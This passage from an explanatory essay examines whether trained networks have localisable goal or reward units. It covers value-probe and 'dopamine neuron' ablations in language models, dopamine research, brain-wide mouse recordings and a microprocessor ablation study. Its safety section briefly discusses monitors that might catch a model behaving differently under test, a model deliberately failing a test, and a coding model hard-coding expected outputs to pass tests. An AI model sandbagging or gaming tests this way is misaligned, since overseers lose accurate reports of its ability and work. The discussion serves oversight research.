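| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The effect is large, and the random comparison shows that removing just any 36 coordinates would not produce it. The researchers also trained a probe with the same design to predict the next token. Removing that probe's top 1% of coordinates did no harm on average, and those coordinates overlapped with the value neurons barely more than expected by chance.

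This outcome was not guaranteed. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that experimenters could often ablate hundreds of neurons without changing the output, and that ablating the neurons a ranking placed last sometimes worked better than ablating those it placed first. The value probe, by contrast, does identify coordinates that affect the model's behavior.

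It is less clear why they matter. In the coin game, deleting the forecast doesn't change the character's moves. A language model might use an estimate of success to decide when to check its work or try another method, in which case losing the estimate would lower its score. But a model that had lost only this estimate should still solve easy problems, so a score of 1.2% after the ablation in layer 5 looks more like the result of general damage to its ability to produce a solution.

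Xu and colleagues tried to show that the damage is specific by testing other abilities after the ablation in layer 2.

| Test | Intact model | Value neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC, science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA, factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions, factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

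This is a single dissociation, so the spared ability may be harder to disrupt. Answer length could explain much of the difference. Suppose the ablation causes a fatal mistake at 0.2% of tokens. A five-token factual answer would avoid such a mistake 99% of the time, and a 400-token solution only 45% of the time. Equal, slight damage to every token would then look like a selective loss of reasoning.

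Comparing mathematics with factual recall also fails to isolate reward. Factual answers can be right or wrong too, so a model with a general estimate of its own success should have one for questions about people and places. If removing the coordinates harms mathematics but spares factual recall, they may serve long calculations rather than reward. The researchers would need to find other coordinates whose removal harms factual recall but not mathematics to complete a double dissociation. They could link the damage to reward only by changing the model's estimate of success without harming the calculation itself.

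### The problem of large activations

Hanna and colleagues' warning that ablating outliers can ruin a model applies here too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes earlier work on a small set of hidden dimensions whose activity is thousands of times the median, whatever the input. The value probe's ranking might select some of these dimensions.

Xu and colleagues tested this objection by removing four known kinds of unusual coordinate or weight in layer 2. Removing the massive activations raised the MATH500 score by 0.8 points. The most harmful of the four removals lowered it by 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. These results make the simplest version of the objection less likely. A tighter control would remove the same number of random coordinates as there are value neurons, with the same range of typical activity.

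The researchers still name large activations as an unresolved confound, along with the possibility that a probe trained on different answers would select different coordinates. In the abstract they say they provide causal evidence, but in the body of the paper they accurately call the ablations preliminary insights and not conclusive causal evidence.

The same problem affects their evidence for stable selection. They compared the original Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning and took the top 1% of coordinates in each. The two sets shared 28.3% of their combined coordinates, or roughly 16 of the 36 in each set, compared with 0.5% for random sets. This overlap suggests that value neurons exist before reinforcement learning and were therefore not created by training on reward. But it could also occur because coordinates with unusually large activity keep their place through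 later training.

Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they do not give its figures, so its outcome is unclear.

### The "dopamine" neurons

Dopamine neurons in animals respond to differences between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues gave the same name to coordinates that track such differences in a model's reasoning. They divided each solution into paragraphs. At the end of a paragraph, they let the model complete the solution several times and counted the correct answers. If 4 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 9 of 10 after it, the temporal-difference error for that paragraph is +0.5.

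A second probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden state. As with the value probe, the researchers removed its least important inputs and found that a few coordinates predicted the errors about as well as all of them. For example, the activity of coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 peaked when a model with poor prospects reached a key step in the solution, and dipped when a model with good prospects made a mistake.

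On average, however, the relationship is weak. For the 7-billion-weight model, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured errors averaged 0.281 over all layers, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. With a threshold of 10 points, it fell to 0.152. The researchers also adjusted each coordinate by its average over the whole response, so the activity they assign to an early paragraph depends partly on text that the model had not yet written.

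The researchers could still use the signal to guide the models. At each paragraph, they generated four continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted improvement. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random and 67.3% when they relied on the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a majority vote over complete answers did almost as well, with 54.2% against 54.6%. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on school mathematics problems. These results don't show that a model uses the signal when it works alone.

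To connect the two groups, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in early layers of a larger Qwen model. The peaks and dips of coordinate 1,517 moved, but zeroing a random 20% of coordinates changed them little. Since zeroing just the top 1% of value neurons badly damages the smaller model's reasoning, zeroing 20% might disturb almost any coordinate in later layers. Measuring coordinates unrelated to prediction errors would show whether the effect is specific.

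In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for a related signal in Llama 3 70B, using tasks that the model had to learn from examples in its prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The reward in such tasks is part of the problem described in the prompt, not the score used to train Llama, so a model could compute prediction errors for the task without any standing drive to earn reward.

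### Expected correctness is not a goal

The value probe learns to predict the chance that the model's answer will be correct, as the researchers define correctness. If they scored answers by length instead, the same procedure would search for coordinates that predict length. Removing those coordinates would be a useful control, because an answer's length, unlike the next token, depends on the whole solution.

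Two models with different goals could make similar estimates of whether their answers will be correct. One might solve problems because it aims to give correct answers, and the other because correct answers win its users' trust for some later purpose. If they were equally good at mathematics, a probe for expected correctness could give the same readings for both. A model that was deliberately failing a test could also accurately estimate a low chance of success, even though its ability was high.

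The maze network comes closer to having a locatable goal, because editing its activity redirected its movements and left it able to navigate a maze. But the edited activity represents where the cheese is, not why the network goes there. Neither study was designed to look for a drive to obtain reward, and neither found one.

### Could someone inspect or change a goal in one place?

Whether a trained system has a single functional unit for its goals matters for AI safety. If it did, inspectors could examine that unit before deployment, engineers could correct a bad goal without changing the system's knowledge and skills, and monitors could check the unit for changes during further training.

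The maze study suggests that removing a goal by editing a network is hard. An engineer who tried to remove cheese-seeking by deleting the 11 known channels would leave the undiscovered mechanisms in place. The network might then ignore the cheese in the mazes the engineer tested but still pursue it in others. In a larger system, the engineer would therefore have to find an edit that works and also show that nothing elsewhere can restore the old behaviour.

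Inspection is somewhat easier, because a monitor can read information from one place even if copies exist elsewhere. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a mismatch between a model's internal estimate of success and its visible behaviour might reveal that the model is acting differently because it has detected a test. They also warn that the probes may need retraining when the model's policy changes substantially, so a monitor could become less accurate during training that alters the model's goals.

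Such a monitor can also miss cheating when the reward itself is flawed. Suppose a programming model earns reward whenever its code passes the tests, and it has learned to write the expected outputs into the code. This code is likely to pass, so even an accurate value probe trained on test results should give it a high forecast, just as it would for code that solves the problem, and could therefore give no warning.

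Researchers could test goal-finding methods on models whose goals they know. They could train pairs of agents to seek different objects with equal skill, then ask another team to identify each agent's goal from its internal activity alone. That team would then try to swap the goals while editing the agents as little as possible. The swap would succeed if each agent pursued the other's object in unfamiliar surroundings, still recognised both objects, and moved as skilfully as before. Adding something like the coin game's button would show whether either agent had also learned to pursue the reward itself.

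## Evidence from brains and from a chip whose design is known

Neuroscientists have been looking for functional units for much longer than AI researchers, who have borrowed many of their terms. Yu and colleagues pair an agent's modules with brain areas, and Xu and colleagues call some of a language model's coordinates dopamine neurons. Treating such names as evidence that the components are real assumes that brains have separate machinery for seeing, valuing and acting, and that training leads networks to develop the same division.

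### What brain damage separates

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave others nearly intact, which is a major reason for believing in specialised brain areas. A woman known as D.F. lost much of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not report the angle of a slot, but she could turn a card to the correct angle and post it through. Conversely, some patients with damage to the parietal lobe, near the top and back of the brain, recognise objects but reach for them inaccurately.

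The neuropsychologists Goodale and Milner explained such cases with two visual pathways, one for identifying objects and another for guiding movements. Researchers still dispute how separate the pathways are. But even fully separate pathways would not match the usual agent diagram, because they divide vision by purpose and group one part of it with action. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* uses the two pathways as an example of a function that is unified in traditional theories but distributed in the brain.

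### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best evidence for a reward component in brains comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for a drop of fruit juice when a small light came on.

At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

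The temporal-difference error from the coin game, δ = *r* + *V*<sub>next</sub> − *V*<sub>now</sub>, gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting:

| Event | *r* | Value before | Value after | δ | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | burst |
| Light comes on after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | burst |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
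| Predicted juice does not arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | drop |

Between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons responded in these ways. The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had developed the algorithm in the early 1980s, before anyone compared it with these recordings. But they had based it on studies of animal learning, so an AI system that uses temporal-difference errors doesn't provide independent evidence that intelligent systems converge on using them.

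Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it usually learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by artificially activating dopamine neurons, after which the rats learned about the added cue. Other researchers inhibited the neurons and produced effects like those of a disappointing outcome. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the interventions changed what the animals learned.

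It is less certain what animals learn from the signal. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the later events, whether or not those events were rewarding. The cues did not gain value of their own, although the simple theory predicts that they should. Dopamine release in one brain area also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the simple theory predicts no error in that case. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the theory can explain this rise with a small change that makes value climb more steeply near the goal.

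Dopamine neurons do not form a self-contained reward unit either. Many of them do not signal reward prediction errors, and according to *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, the ones that do signal them depend on the hippocampus for some of their information about what to expect. Value estimates are more widespread. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists reports of value signals in the amygdala, the striatum and several parts of the cortex, including areas involved in movement.

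### Recording from a whole mouse brain

Most of those reports come from laboratories that recorded from different areas during different tasks. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, set out to record from nearly the whole brain during one task. In its founding statement, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) divided a decision into sensing, predicting reward, drawing on past experience, and selecting and carrying out an action. They expected the signals for these steps to be spread across many areas.

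*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

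The patch was sometimes faint or invisible. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could guess the side from recent trials. The mice were right on 81.4% of all trials and on 58.7% of those where the patch was invisible.

The researchers inserted probes 699 times, reaching 279 brain areas. The probes detected 621,733 separate sources of activity, many of them small groups of neurons. Of these sources, 75,708 were clearly single neurons, and the main analysis covered 201 areas with enough single neurons.

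| Signal | Period analysed | How widely it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | first 0.1 s after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Direction of the choice | last 0.1 s before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
| Speed of the wheel | 0.2 s before to 1 s after the wheel began to move | decodable in 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward or error | first 0.2 s after feedback | decodable in nearly every region |

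The first two rows count individual neurons and the last two count regions, so they are not directly comparable. The neuron counts also come from a stricter test, which compared trials that differed in only one respect. Without that precaution, a neuron that responds to the patch would also seem to signal the choice, because a trained mouse usually turns the wheel in the correct direction. When the researchers pooled the neurons in each region and took a similar precaution, they found information about the patch's side in 104 regions.

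Vision comes closest to a separate component. Activity distinguishing left from right patches appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex, and after about 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds and built up gradually there, in regions whose activity also reflected the coming choice. The early stages of vision are therefore fairly distinct, but the recordings show no clear boundary between perception and decision.

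The reward result is the hardest to interpret because mice lick the water they receive as a reward. Activity across the brain rose and fell about ten times a second during reward delivery and was closely linked to the licking. Meshulam and colleagues think movement explains more of the response than reward does. They suggest recording from mice that are no longer thirsty, since the same licking would then bring little reward.

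### Why a signal can be everywhere and matter in one place

Decoding a choice from a brain region does not show that the region helps to make it, just as probing a network does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. The area that selects a movement may send copies of its command to many other areas, which can use them to prepare for the movement's consequences. A decoder would then find the choice in all these areas even if only one of them made it.

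Decoding also improves with the number of neurons, even if each one contributes little. Suppose that a neuron's average activity on left and right choices differs by 0.2 standard deviations. A decoder that uses only this neuron will be right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With *n* independent neurons of the same kind, the separation grows to

$$d = 0.2\sqrt{n}$$

With 100 neurons, *d* is 2, and the best decoder is right about 84% of the time. A decoder can therefore identify the choice accurately from a region where no neuron specialises in it.

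The neuroscientist Paul Cisek objects that if a representation is anything from which a quantity can be decoded, then a heartbeat represents running speed. He wrote this in an email that a correspondent posted with his permission under the title *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*.

Meshulam and colleagues show that information about the choice is widespread before the wheel moves, but they go too far when they say their data rule out a model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. They did not silence any regions, and they cite earlier studies in which silencing regions with decision-related activity sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Those studies do not prove that the silenced regions are normally unused, because other regions may be able to take over. To find out which regions the task requires, experimenters would have to silence them separately and in combination,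 and check whether the mouse fails to see the patch, stops caring about the water, or cannot turn the wheel.

### Cisek's alternative to successive stages

In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, Cisek (2007) doubts that the traditional stages are the right ones to look for. In the usual account, the brain builds a description of the world, decides what to do, and then plans the movement. Cisek says an animal constantly has to settle both which action to take and exactly how to carry it out. Under his *affordance competition hypothesis*, the brain begins to prepare several possible actions at once. These preparations compete, and incoming information about rewards, risks and goals strengthens some and weakens others until one wins.

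On the usual account, a monkey that sees a grape on its left and a nut on its right identifies both, compares their value and then plans one reach. On Cisek's account, it prepares both reaches while it works out which food it prefers. The value of each food affects this preparation directly, so there may be no separate place in the brain where the monkey decides before its movement areas become involved.

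Some evidence comes from single brain areas that seem to do several jobs. Researchers have credited one part of the parietal cortex, the lateral intraparietal area, with controlling gaze, representing space around the body and representing the expected benefit of a choice. Most diagrams would put these jobs in separate boxes. In reaching experiments described in Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action*, people who must start moving before they know which of two targets is correct first aim between them. This could be the average of two competing plans, but a single plan to head for the middle and correct later would produce the same movement. The lab calls the hypothesis of competing plans "influential, but largely untested".

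The brain-wide map fits Cisek's view in one respect, because some regions carry information about both the patch and the choice. But it does not show two prepared movements competing, and a single decision copied to many areas could also produce widespread choice signals.

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), Cisek argues that categories inherited from psychology may not correspond to real divisions in the brain. He thinks researchers should instead derive their categories from evolution, by tracing how simple feedback control of an animal's interaction with the world became more elaborate. If he is right, an AI diagram that borrows the psychological categories from neuroscience has the same problem.

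Engineers have also adapted Cisek's hypothesis that selecting and specifying an action happen in parallel. The robot controller in *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* instead does them in separate passes. It first searches broadly for promising actions, then refines them in a second search, and it scores the options with a built-in reward system. Its biological inspiration therefore does not guarantee that it works as a brain does.

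### Breaking a game console's processor

Nobody has a complete design of a brain to check these theories against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that people understand, the processor of a 1970s Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and interfere with any of its 3,510 transistors.

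"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. It simulated damage to each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
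| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip has no part specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and every program can use them. A neuroscientist who did not know the design might still call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". One of these and a transistor that only Space Invaders needs would together give a perfect double dissociation.

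Suppose that one transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit, and that only Donkey Kong, of the three games, needs a carry before its first frame. Damaging the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it as well. The damage reveals a real causal dependence, but the experimenter names the transistor after the game instead of the operation it supports.

Recording from the chip led to similar mistakes. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in visual areas respond to light. Yet Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they show as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness.

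The chip has real components. One circuit decodes instructions, others store numbers, and another does arithmetic, and engineers know which area of the silicon each occupies. Jonas and Kording also tried a statistical method that infers influence from whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly found that the storage circuits affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but missed the accumulator's influence on them. Since the methods failed on a chip that has modules, a search that finds no modules in a trained network may also have missed ones that exist.

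Jonas and Kording think damaging the chip would be more informative if they could make it repeat a single operation, such as one calculation, during the test. Booting a game involves many operations at once, and a blank screen shows only that one of them went wrong.

### How a trained network differs from the chip

The comparison is unfair to ablation in some ways. A processor reads its program from memory, so the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game cartridge, and damaging the chip cannot locate them. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a network trained on several games could have a part that serves only one of them, which this chip could not. Language models are a mixed case because their weights store skills, but they also follow instructions in the prompt, somewhat as a processor follows a program.

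The chip is also fragile. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors, 44% of the total, stopped every game, whereas large networks often tolerate the loss of hundreds of neurons. Testing one part at a time suits the chip, where each transistor is essential to its circuit, better than it suits networks, where one job may depend on many neurons at once.

AI researchers can also run the more controlled experiments that Jonas and Kording wanted. For example, Han and colleagues' minimal pairs isolate a computation much better than a whole game does. Researchers can measure small losses of accuracy rather than only success or failure, and restore the network exactly after each experiment.

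The problem of naming a part's function remains. If ablating part of the network stops the coin game's character from avoiding holes, that part might have detected holes, estimated danger or turned the character left. An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by testing whether the network can still report the holes, whether it still predicts a low score beside one, and whether the character still turns left to reach a coin.

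### What a borrowed name is worth

Little of the evidence about a brain component applies to an AI component just because the two share a name, as dopamine shows. The best-supported part of the analogy is between dopamine and the temporal-difference error, which engineers write training programs to calculate. Most AI systems no longer use that error once deployed, whereas brains keep learning and using their teaching signals throughout life.

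The activity of Xu and colleagues' "dopamine neurons" is only weakly correlated with changes in a model's chance of success, whereas activating real dopamine neurons changed what animals learned. A model that has stopped training can't learn by changing its weights, but a similar signal could still affect how it uses the examples in its prompt. Until someone shows such an effect, the name is supported only by similar activity, not by evidence of a shared function.

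The brain evidence is no better a guide to perception and action. Brain damage can impair vision for one purpose and spare it for another, and information about choices and movements is widespread in the brain. Similar behaviour in AI systems and animals would not settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues' modular agents steered about as accurately as macaques after changes to the task, but the internal workings of the two could still be very different.

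A name borrowed from neuroscience can still lead researchers to a good experiment, as brain imaging did for Han and colleagues. The brain scans gave them a reason to look for a division in language models, but the evidence for it comes from their ablations.
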